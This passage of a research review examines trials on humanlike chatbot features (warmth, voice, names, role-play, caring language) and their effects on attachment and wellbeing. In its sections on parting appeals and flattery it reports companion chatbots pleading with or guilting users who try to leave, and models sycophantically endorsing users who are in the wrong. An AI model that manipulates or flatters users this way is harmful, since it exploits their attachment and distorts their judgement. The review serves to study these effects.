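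The 0.28 figure describes single replies to test prompts, as judged by a machine, and companies have since replaced many of the models tested. It also doesn't measure how much a feature ban would achieve. The six-point gap in separation distress is between warm versions and versions colder than an unaltered Llama. A rule that stopped a chatbot claiming to have feelings but left its humour and its interest in the user's day would probably leave it much warmer than those cold versions. The trial changed all these behaviours together, so we can't tell which of them caused the attachment.

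### The goodbye test

People may report sadness in a survey because it seems polite, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. The pay was the same either way, so people who said goodbye gave up some of their own time.

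Forty-four per cent of participants said goodbye. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left without saying it, averaging 66 points against 36, which suggests that the survey question measured something real. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate dose, but people with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not statistically significant.

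So the one behavioural measure of attachment supports the dose curve, but not the simple claim that warmer chatbots lead to more goodbyes. It's unclear why people said goodbye to the coldest chatbot. They may not have enjoyed it much, since 15.8 per cent felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent at the other doses.

Some of the goodbyes were surely just politeness, since people often say please and thank you to chatbots. But the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study, so this comparison is only suggestive.

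### No effect on mental health

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and contact with friends and family. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to either. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

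Those intervals are narrow enough to make any sizeable average harm or benefit to UK adults within four weeks unlikely. People felt slightly better (by 2.5 points out of 100) right after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's warmth. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Compared with a group that had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional group missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed. That interpretation again relies on comparing two studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

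The argument for banning humanlike features is that they increase attachment, which then harms users. The trial gives good evidence in adults that humanlike behaviour increases attachment, but no evidence that this attachment made people unwell on average. Rarer or slower harms could still justify a ban.

### What "one in 23" means

Besides the averages, the researchers looked at whether each participant's liking for the chatbot and separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2 per cent of participants, the largest group, and both fell for 18.1 per cent. Another 13.8 per cent liked the chatbot more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23.0 per cent liked it less but became sadder to stop, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile.

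Relationship-seeking versions multiplied the odds of this profile by 1.28. Because odds ratios are hard to picture, the researchers converted this one into the number of people who would have to use a relationship-seeking chatbot, rather than a relationship-avoiding one, for one more person to develop the profile. As an illustration, we can assume that 20.5 per cent of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot fit the profile anyway, a base rate consistent with both published figures.

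Odds without relationship-seeking: 0.205 ÷ 0.795 ≈ 0.258

Odds with it: 0.258 × 1.28 ≈ 0.330

Share with it: 0.330 ÷ 1.330 ≈ 24.8 per cent

Difference: 24.8 − 20.5 = 4.3 percentage points

One extra person in every 1 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 23

The figure was one in 11 for people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

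The profile depends only on the direction of two trends, so it doesn't show that one in 23 users becomes addicted. A user whose sadness rose from 10 to 14 out of 100 while her liking fell from 80 to 78 would fit it, even if she used the chatbot only for the ten minutes she was paid for and still saw her friends. Emotional dependence involves harm, loss of control or displaced relationships, and the profile measures none of these.

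The profile is also biased against a chatbot that starts out well. The relationship-seeking versions were much more engaging on the first day, so their ratings had more room to fall, and participants still rated them about four points more engaging at the end. A person could therefore count as "liking it less" while enjoying the chatbot more than most people with a cold version did.

The estimate is also uncertain. The researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which implies a conventional 95 per cent interval from roughly no effect to one person in 11. The profile is best treated as an early sign that some people's attachment does not match their enjoyment, and a clinician would need to know much more to make a diagnosis.

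### Replika against word games

Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) instead compared a companion chatbot with word games. They randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing games such as Wordle, and analysed the 155 who finished.

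The groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with only 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the other, a trial this size will often miss differences smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so its null result is much weaker evidence than Kirk and colleagues'. Replika did not seem especially hard to give up. Among those who answered a survey four weeks later, 22 per cent of the Replika group had kept using it after the study, while 62 per cent of the other group had kept playing the word games.

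Guingrich and Graziano think the overall result hides a path through anthropomorphism. Within the Replika group, people who began the study wanting company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more. Multiplying the two steps gives the size of the path:

0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

This was a bit more than half of the total association between wanting company and reporting a social effect. But loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism, which complicates Epley and colleagues' idea that people who lack company are more inclined to find it in things. Perhaps anthropomorphism depends on wanting to talk to someone right now, which not every lonely person does.

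This kind of result, called mediation, is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Participants were randomly assigned to use Replika, but not to see it as a person, so comparing Replika users with one another has the same problems as a survey. A man who gives everything high marks will rate the chatbot as more humanlike and more influential. A woman whose chats helped her make up with her brother may see the chatbot as more human as a result. Either pattern would produce the path that Guingrich and Graziano found, even if anthropomorphism had no effect on relationships.

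The word games provide a nice check on this. Some players attributed humanlike qualities to the games, and those players also reported that the games had affected their social lives more. The coefficient for this step was 0.31, practically the same as the 0.30 for Replika. It's hard to believe that seeing Wordle as humanlike changes anyone's friendships, so some of the link in the Replika group probably reflects how people fill in surveys. (Wanting company did not predict anthropomorphism of the games, so the first step does look specific to the chatbot.)

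Even if the path is real, it did not lead to harm in this trial. People who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly said that it had helped their relationships, and they scored no differently from others on a separate scale of social health. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, takes the study to suggest that a chatbot affects people's other relationships only if they see it as humanlike. That claim seems too strong to base on a correlation among 78 people.

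The same caution applies to Kirk and colleagues' results. Their chatbot's behaviour caused people to see it as more of a friend and to become more attached to it, but the trial can't establish that the first effect produced the second.

### Newer trials, and their disagreements

The largest trial so far compares more personal use of AI with less. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, half in each group, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The conversation group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone.

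Kirk and colleagues, who found no effect on health, compared warm chatbots with cold ones, whereas the French trial compared people who talked to AI about personal matters with people who mostly didn't. The two results could both be true if personal conversations with AI do slight harm however warm the AI is. In that case the French trial would support restricting access, or certain uses, more than it would support banning humanlike features.

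This result doesn't deserve too much weight, though. A trial of that size can detect differences of around 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically clear effect can still be very small. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might prolong rumination and leave someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. If so, being told to go over one's personal life every day may be part of the problem, and a diary might have had a similar effect.

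UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students either texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas points out that the students who texted each other had briefly met face to face beforehand, which gave the human partners a slight advantage in the comparison.

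Other trials with students found benefits. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes one with 120 very lonely Chinese college students. Those assigned to Replika were less lonely than the control group after one, three and five months. They followed a detailed plan that included academic help and sharing their feelings. They probably knew which group was supposed to improve, so the result may partly reflect what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

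Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial, with 977 university students aged 18 to 32, in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*. Over 12 weeks, an AI programme for psychological support reduced anxiety more than either group therapy or a waiting list did, and the advantage remained three months later. Kirk and colleagues tested a general-purpose model that had not been trained for therapy, and they don't extend their findings to models that have. If younger people respond as these students did, a law that kept teenagers from all emotional conversation with AI could deprive some of them of help.

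### What carries over to teenagers

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned under-18s to different chatbots for several weeks. The UBC trial's first-semester students come closest in age, but that trial did not vary how humanlike the chatbot was.

The direction of Kirk and colleagues' attachment result probably carries over to teenagers. They found it in a cross-section of the adult population, so it doesn't depend on users being lonely or already fond of companion chatbots. The developmental research Neugnot-Cerioli describes gives reasons to expect teenagers to respond more than adults to signs of approval and affection, and it's hard to see why they would not respond at all.

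A larger effect is plausible among teenagers who use chatbots for roleplay, but nobody has measured it. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes on 20 days, or 100 to 200 minutes in total. A teenager who spends two hours an evening on roleplay would exceed that within two evenings. She would also have picked the character herself, and would be talking to it because she wanted to, not because she was paid. Kirk and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could check whether the youngest adults became more attached than the rest. The answer would be imprecise, because a representative sample of 2,028 adults contains only about 200 people aged 18 to 24.

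The dose curve may not carry over to teenagers either. Adults were put off by the warmest version, perhaps because it was warmer than they expected a machine to be. A 13-year-old who has grown up with effusive fictional characters might expect more warmth, so her attachment could keep rising at levels where an adult's fell.

Teenagers who already have an AI companion may also react differently from newcomers. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already used AI companions to talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for a month. From the third week, they began to see it more as they saw their own companion. If teenagers do the same, removing humanlike features might help those already attached to a companion less than those who have never had one.

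The lack of any effect on mental health is the finding least safe to apply to teenagers. Four weeks of short conversations did adults no measurable harm on average, but adults have mostly finished learning how to make friends. If teenagers missed some of that practice, it might not show up on a loneliness questionnaire for years. Researchers could begin to test this without exposing anyone to a warmer chatbot than they already use. They could recruit teenage chatbot users, with their parents' consent, give a random half of them a toned-down version, and compare how much time each group spends with friends by the end of the school year.

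## Names, characters, voices and first-person speech

Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot warmer in several ways at once, so their trial doesn't show which behaviour a legislature should ban. Features that give a chatbot an identity seem easier to regulate, because anyone can check whether a product has a human name, a voice or a backstory, or refers to itself as "I". Experiments with adults show that a voice makes a chatbot seem more humanlike, but that the word "I" mostly doesn't. There is much less evidence on names and characters. Adults who spoke to a chatbot for a month did not become detectably more dependent on it than adults who typed.

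### Names

People mostly give personal names to individuals, so a chatbot with one could suggest that someone in particular is behind the text. "ChatGPT" sounds like a product, whereas "Emma" suggests a woman, and perhaps her age. A user who mentions Emma to a friend also has to choose between "she" and "it".

Araujo (2018), in *Living up to the chatbot hype*, asked 175 people to change the delivery address on an imaginary flower order using a chatbot. Those who used one called Emma rated it 1.17 points more humanlike, on a seven-point scale, than others rated one called ChatBotX. But Emma also wrote informally, and its users opened with "hello" and closed with "goodbye", whereas ChatBotX's users typed "start" and "quit". Araujo concludes that humanlike language or a name was enough to change the impression, but the experiment can't show whether the name or the language was responsible. Overall,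 Emma didn't give people a stronger sense of dealing with another being. Araujo suggests that back-and-forth chat may be enough to create that sense.

A much larger experiment with a modern language model has the same problem. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. Half got a chatbot called Alex, or a local equivalent, with a human emoji, an informal tone and replies that varied in speed and length. The other half got a chatbot with a robot emoji and quick, neutral replies. The researchers separately varied how warm the chatbot was and whether it asked friendly follow-up questions.

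The name and its accompanying features raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, warmth raised them by 0.18, and the two together raised them by 0.39. People did not think the most humanlike version was more intelligent or conscious than the plainest one. They wrote about a quarter of a standard deviation more to it, but they didn't trust it more. In a game with real stakes, they entrusted it with almost exactly as many points as the plainest version received, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations.

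The results also varied by country. Humanlike design made Brazilians more inclined to trust AI and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants became less inclined to do either when they got the version with the name and its accompanying features but not the warmth. With about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are only suggestive, but they give legislatures reason to be careful with findings from abroad.

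PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes a test that comes closer to isolating the name. The researchers gave 298 adults advice from their romantic partner, a standard robo-advisor or one called Alex. According to the headline, humanising the advisor could make it as trusted as a partner, which would be a large effect for one word. But trusting someone's advice is different from being attached to them, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no gain in trust from a whole set of humanlike features.

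In all these experiments the researchers chose the name. When users choose it themselves, the name may be a result of attachment, since someone who already loves a chatbot has a good reason to name it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed about 800 Reddit posts, mostly about losing a chatbot to an update, a shutdown or the user's own decision to leave. Users who strongly anthropomorphised the chatbot, for example by giving it a personal name, calling it "he" or "she", or writing about it as a partner, tended to describe more intense grief. The researchers report only that strong anthropomorphism and grief occur together, and they have no separate result for names.

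A law could stop a company from launching a chatbot called Emma, but a fifteen-year-old could still type "I'm going to call you Emma". At most, the law could stop the chatbot from answering to that name.

There is too little evidence on names alone to support a rule against them. A company could gather better evidence cheaply by randomly dividing its new adult users into three equal groups. One group would get an unnamed chatbot, one would get a named chatbot, and one would be invited to pick a name. After a month, the company would ask all the users how sad they would be to lose the chatbot.

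### The word "I"

When a person says "I", the word refers to somebody with a mind. Freire and colleagues call the habit of finding a mind in humanlike text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They list self-reference among the patterns that trigger it.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues had 2,165 American adults use a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered either in text alone or in text and speech. "I" made people rate the information as more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), Cohn, Cooper and colleagues used the same two variations to compare 1,530 adults from four generations. Again, "I" had no general effect.

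Grammar may explain why. Freire and colleagues point out that a verb such as "say" encourages readers to treat its subject as an intentional speaker. "The system recommends seeing a doctor" still presents the system as giving advice, so replacing "I" with "the system" changes less than it seems to.

These experiments used factual information on matters such as medication and cooking, so they don't show what effect "I" has in a sentence like "I missed you". The claim to have missed someone is probably more important there than the pronoun, since "the system missed you" makes the same claim. A ban on "I" would also prohibit harmless sentences such as "I can't open that file". Lawmakers who worry about claimed feelings would do better to address those claims directly.

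### Voice

A voice conveys details that text leaves out, such as sex, age, mood and hesitation, so listeners can more easily imagine a particular speaker. In both of Cohn's studies, adults who got speech as well as text saw the system as more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. This is the most consistent result for any single identity feature.

Small details of speech can also change what people do outside a laboratory. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers responded about 11 per cent less often when the voice chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot, and more often when it used humanlike touches such as interjections. Responding to a chatbot, however, is not the same as forming a bond with it.

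Teenagers may not be the group most impressed by a voice. In the 2026 study by Cohn and colleagues, adults aged 18 to 26 found the system less humanlike and less conscious than older generations did, and trusted it less. Speech raised anthropomorphism without any detectable difference between generations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found a similar pattern in text conversations with 1,100 people in ten countries. In their model, ratings of humanlikeness depend on age like this:

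rating = constant + 0.058 × age − 0.0006 × age²

The predicted rating peaks at about age 48 (0.058 ÷ (2 × 0.0006)) and is roughly half a point lower, on the five-point scale, at age 18. People who grew up with chatbots may find fluent conversation less remarkable.

Extending that curve down to age 13 would be rash. A teenager could also see a chatbot as less like a person than her grandmother does, yet care more about its approval. Neugnot-Cerioli's developmental argument is mainly about this.

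### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Testing whether a voice leads to attachment or harm requires a longer trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: ordinary ChatGPT in text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in both tone and content.

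They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some participants talked about whatever they liked, some got a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combined with the three versions, this made nine groups. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that 2,539 people joined and 981 completed the study, or about 109 per group. Their average age was 40, and most had never used a companion chatbot.

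The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). They found no significant effect of the assigned version or conversation type on any of the four.

Many people have read a different account of this trial. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that both voices were associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text. Those results came from comparing people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time. This undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because being assigned text or a voice affected how long people used the chatbot. Eight minutes a day was unusually long for the text group, which averaged 4.35 minutes, but less unusual for people using the engaging voice. Matching people on minutes therefore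 compares keener text users with less keen voice users, which alone could make a voice look protective.

The comparison also involved more than a voice. Automated classifiers found that the text version was the most emotionally supportive of the three.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes of use per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Chatbot messages that were empathetic | 47% | 29% | 43% |
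| Chatbot messages that validated the user's feelings | 15% | 9% | 11% |

So people who heard a voice generally heard a less sympathetic chatbot. If both a voice and sympathy increase dependence, the effect of adding a voice could have been cancelled out by the effect of reducing sympathy. Phang and colleagues add that people in the voice groups could also type to ChatGPT, which would have made the groups more alike.

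The result is still useful to lawmakers because it shows that voice is unlikely to have a large effect on the average adult within a month. It is weaker evidence about heavy users of companion chatbots, because participants averaged only 1.45 on a five-point scale of dependence after the first week and most did little more than the daily minimum. More than 60 per cent of those who joined did not complete the study, so the groups may also have become less comparable.

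### Why heavier users did worse

Participants who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so, as in a survey, heavier use may not have caused these outcomes.

The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the study that could affect both chatbot use and loneliness. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week might talk to ChatGPT every night and end the month lonelier because of the breakup. The order of events is even less clear for dependence, because the researchers first measured it after a week of use, and someone who is becoming dependent will use the chatbot more. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang is wary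 of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

404 Media reports that a study also linked chatbot use with loneliness. The study surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, and they also chose how much to use a chatbot.

Comparisons of voice and text can be misleading when users choose the mode themselves. When Phang and colleagues compared ordinary ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's records, most of their classifiers for emotional content were three to ten times as likely to detect it in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, text conversations were more emotional. The trial's voices had special instructions, which may account for some of the reversal, but people who want an emotional conversation probably also tend to choose voice.

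In the trial, people given the engaging voice spent about 42 per cent longer with the chatbot than people who typed, and random assignment makes it likely that the version they were given caused the difference. Engaging voice with no set topic was also the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users. If longer use is harmful, an engaging voice could harm some people by keeping them talking. The average difference was under two minutes a day, though, so a trial of this size might not detect its effects. Researchers could test whether longer use causes harm by capping the daily minutes of a random half of heavy users.

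### Role-play characters

Character.AI users write their own characters, often borrowing from films and games, and publish them for others to talk to. The service had 18 million characters by 2025, according to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

When a chatbot plays an existing fictional character, users may already know and care about that character. A fan who opens a chat with a wizard from *Harry Potter* already knows his friends and his temper, and may have adored him for years, so the impression of a person doesn't depend on the chatbot's first few messages. Even the way a model is described may affect how people see it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people credit language models with different mental capacities when the models are presented as companions.

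Ma and colleagues analysed 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI forum on Reddit. They describe users as both performers, who play a part in the story, and directors, who shape how the other character behaves. Some users came for company, and others came because they loved the fictional world. The emotional outcomes included attachment and embarrassment.

Directing a character seems to require knowing that the character is fictional. A girl who writes that her vampire is jealous may be describing the plot, and researchers could easily misread her answer if a survey asked whether her chatbot has feelings. But knowing that a story is made up does not always keep people from getting attached. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who had role-played as a prince protected by a female knight. He uninstalled the app because he was spending more and more time in that world, and then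 felt empty and "broken", although he knew that she was "just lines of code".

New York's law has a clause on human or fictional characters, but the evidence does little to show whether fiction makes attachment stronger or weaker. Forum posts can't settle the question, because they come from people who sought out role-play and cared enough to write about it. A direct test would have the same model play a character for some adults and talk plainly to others, with equal warmth, for several weeks. Even a clear result would be hard to turn into a design rule, because a character's backstory is often written by another user, who may also be a teenager.

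## Caring language, emotional appeals and flattery

A chatbot can tell a child that it cares about her, plead with her not to log off, or assure her that she was right in a quarrel, even if it has no name, voice or character. Laws tend to group these behaviours together, but in experiments they have different effects. Sympathetic replies make people feel close to a chatbot. Emotional appeals at the end of a conversation keep adults typing, even if they have only just started using the chatbot. Flattery, even when coldly worded, makes adults more certain that they are right and slightly more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice. Most of this evidence comes from adults, but one experiment tested caring language on children.

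### What 11- to 15-year-olds made of two chatbots

Kim and colleagues registered their hypotheses before having American families read two chats about a student ignored by her classmates. They call one chatbot's style relational and the other's transparent, and the two styles differ in at least five ways.

| What the chatbot does | Relational chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the bad news | "Oh no, that must've really hurt!" | "That sounds challenging." |
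| Refers to its own feelings | "I hate that happened to you" | "AI doesn't experience feelings" |
| Promises to be there | "I'm always here to listen to you, anytime" | Makes no promise |
| Suggests speaking up | "I think sharing them could really help" | "Research shows clearly sharing feelings can help improve teamwork" |
| Praises the student | "That's super brave of you!" | "That seems like a thoughtful decision" |

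Both the transparent and the relational chatbot are kind, and in both chats the student decides to talk to her group again. Only the transparent one presents the classmates' side, suggesting that groups sometimes overlook good ideas "unintentionally".

Among the 253 adolescents who chose a chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8 per cent preferred the relational one, which said it cared, and 13.8 per cent preferred the transparent one, which denied having feelings. Another 27 wanted to chat with neither, almost as many as the roughly 35 who chose the transparent one. When asked which they would prefer for their child, parents were about twice as likely as the adolescents to choose the transparent chatbot (28.8 per cent), but most still chose the relational one (53.4 per cent).

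The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. The widest gap was in emotional closeness, where the relational chatbot averaged 3.62 and the transparent one 2.83. They found the relational chatbot more humanlike (4.03 against 3.30) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64).

Kim and colleagues report that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a company could drop the caring language at little cost. The averages were 4.29 for the relational chatbot and 3.88 for the transparent one, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But that gap is larger than the one in trust, which was significant. The researchers' test adjusted for characteristics of the children, and the adjustment seems to have made a difference. Without it, the standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance would typically move it, can be at most:

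(1.04 + 1.14) ÷ √284 ≈ 0.13

The adolescents probably found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, though they rated both chatbots well above the middle of the scale. The gap between the two sets of ratings was 0.41, and their standard deviations were 1.04 and 1.14.

Children who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents. They scored 46.6 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while those who preferred the transparent chatbot scored 51.9. They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress (55.8 against 51.6). Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents. That conclusion may be too strong for anxiety, because the children who preferred the relational chatbot were close to average, while the few who preferred the transparent one were less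 anxious than average.

A single question measured emotional closeness, with children placing the chatbot between "not emotionally close" and "emotionally close". Children could have answered it by judging how close the chatbot seemed to the student in the story, without feeling anything for the chatbot themselves. The families were also unusually familiar with the technology. Fifty-eight per cent of the children had used a companion app such as Character.AI or Replika, compared with 8 per cent of children in the Australian survey.

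Because the styles differ in several ways at once, a legislature can't use the experiment to decide which behaviour to forbid. Some children may have liked the promise to be there, and others may just have found the transparent chatbot impersonal.

### Feeling understood

People usually grow closer when one reveals something personal and the other responds with understanding, validation and care. Psychologists call the feeling of getting such a response *perceived partner responsiveness*. *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can produce that feeling too.

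In the first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about whatever they liked. Some got a warm, empathetic chatbot, some got a factual one that avoided emotional language, and the rest got the model's default style. The warm chatbot made people feel closer to it, feel a greater sense of belonging and think it more capable of emotion. The default chatbot scored about the same as the factual one. Most participants in the research were young adults, Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*.

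The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied whether the chatbot made small talk or asked personal questions adapted from an exercise that helps strangers become close. The warm style mattered more than the personal questions, which increased closeness only indirectly. People who got personal questions disclosed more, those who disclosed more felt better understood, and those who felt better understood felt closer to the chatbot. The last two steps are correlations, so they have the same weakness as Guingrich and Graziano's path through anthropomorphism. The evidence for the warm style's effect is stronger because the researchers assigned the style, but it covers only a single short chat.

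If users feel close to a chatbot because they feel understood, banning chatbots from claiming feelings would leave much of the cause in place. A chatbot that replies "That sounds painful, and anyone would be upset" has claimed no feelings, yet the user may well feel understood. But Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that feeling understood isn't the whole explanation. Their transparent chatbot told the student, "It makes sense to feel left out", and children still rated it much less close than the relational one.

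### Appeals at parting

When a user says goodbye, some companion chatbots try to keep them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often this happens on six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by hints that the chatbot would suffer. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some possessive replies may have come from characters designed to be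 possessive. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a company can evidently build a companion app that doesn't use these tactics.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults (average age 42) talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 adults (average age 46) read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

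| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

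The researchers describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement. The ratio is so high partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective reply produced about three extra messages and kept people 82 seconds longer. That is little extra time on one evening, but it would add up for a teenager who says goodbye to several characters every night.

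People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages. Among 250 participants who kept replying after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters said again that they were leaving, including one who told the chatbot Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

A third experiment, with 1,160 adults (average age 42), found that the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The tactic therefore does not depend on attachment. A chatbot can use it to prolong a conversation with a new user, so a law aimed only at emotional bonds would miss such cases.

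The neediest reply was the least effective at keeping people in the conversation and greatly increased their intention to quit, so companies already have a commercial reason to remove it. They have less reason to remove the teaser, which was the most effective reply and did not make people more inclined to quit. The teaser also expresses no emotion, so a ban on emotional language might not cover it. A rule requiring chatbots to accept a goodbye would cover all five tactics.

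These results may not hold for teenagers. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that guilt usually requires an established relationship, and their participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The Reddit user whose character acted upset whenever the user planned to be away had a much longer history with it. Pleading that irritates a 42-year-old might work on a 14-year-old who believes she is hurting a friend, but the researchers leave the study of adolescents to future work.

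Companies also write some emotional appeals themselves. Shen and colleagues quote Character.AI's 2025 account-deletion screen, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". A legislature could regulate such a message more easily than a generated reply, because the wording is fixed and an inspector can read it.

### Flattery and reliance

Sympathy and sycophancy are easy to confuse. A chatbot can recognise that a boy is angry with his friend without agreeing that he was right to leave the friend out of his party. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions, on average, 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 per cent of a set of Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

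In one experiment, 800 American adults discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. After eight rounds, those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and 0.6 points more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

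Another experiment tested flattery and warmth separately. In it, 804 adults imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's reply, which either took their side or didn't, in either a friendly or a machine-like tone. Taking their side made people surer that they were right, but the tone made no detectable difference to their judgement, so a company could remove phrases like "I'm here for you" without reducing this effect.

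However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. In the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because the alternative was so harsh.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited 1,364 adults who matched the American population on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. The three chatbots had the same instructions on tone. Over three weeks, each participant with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, many of which involved a questionable decision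 such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

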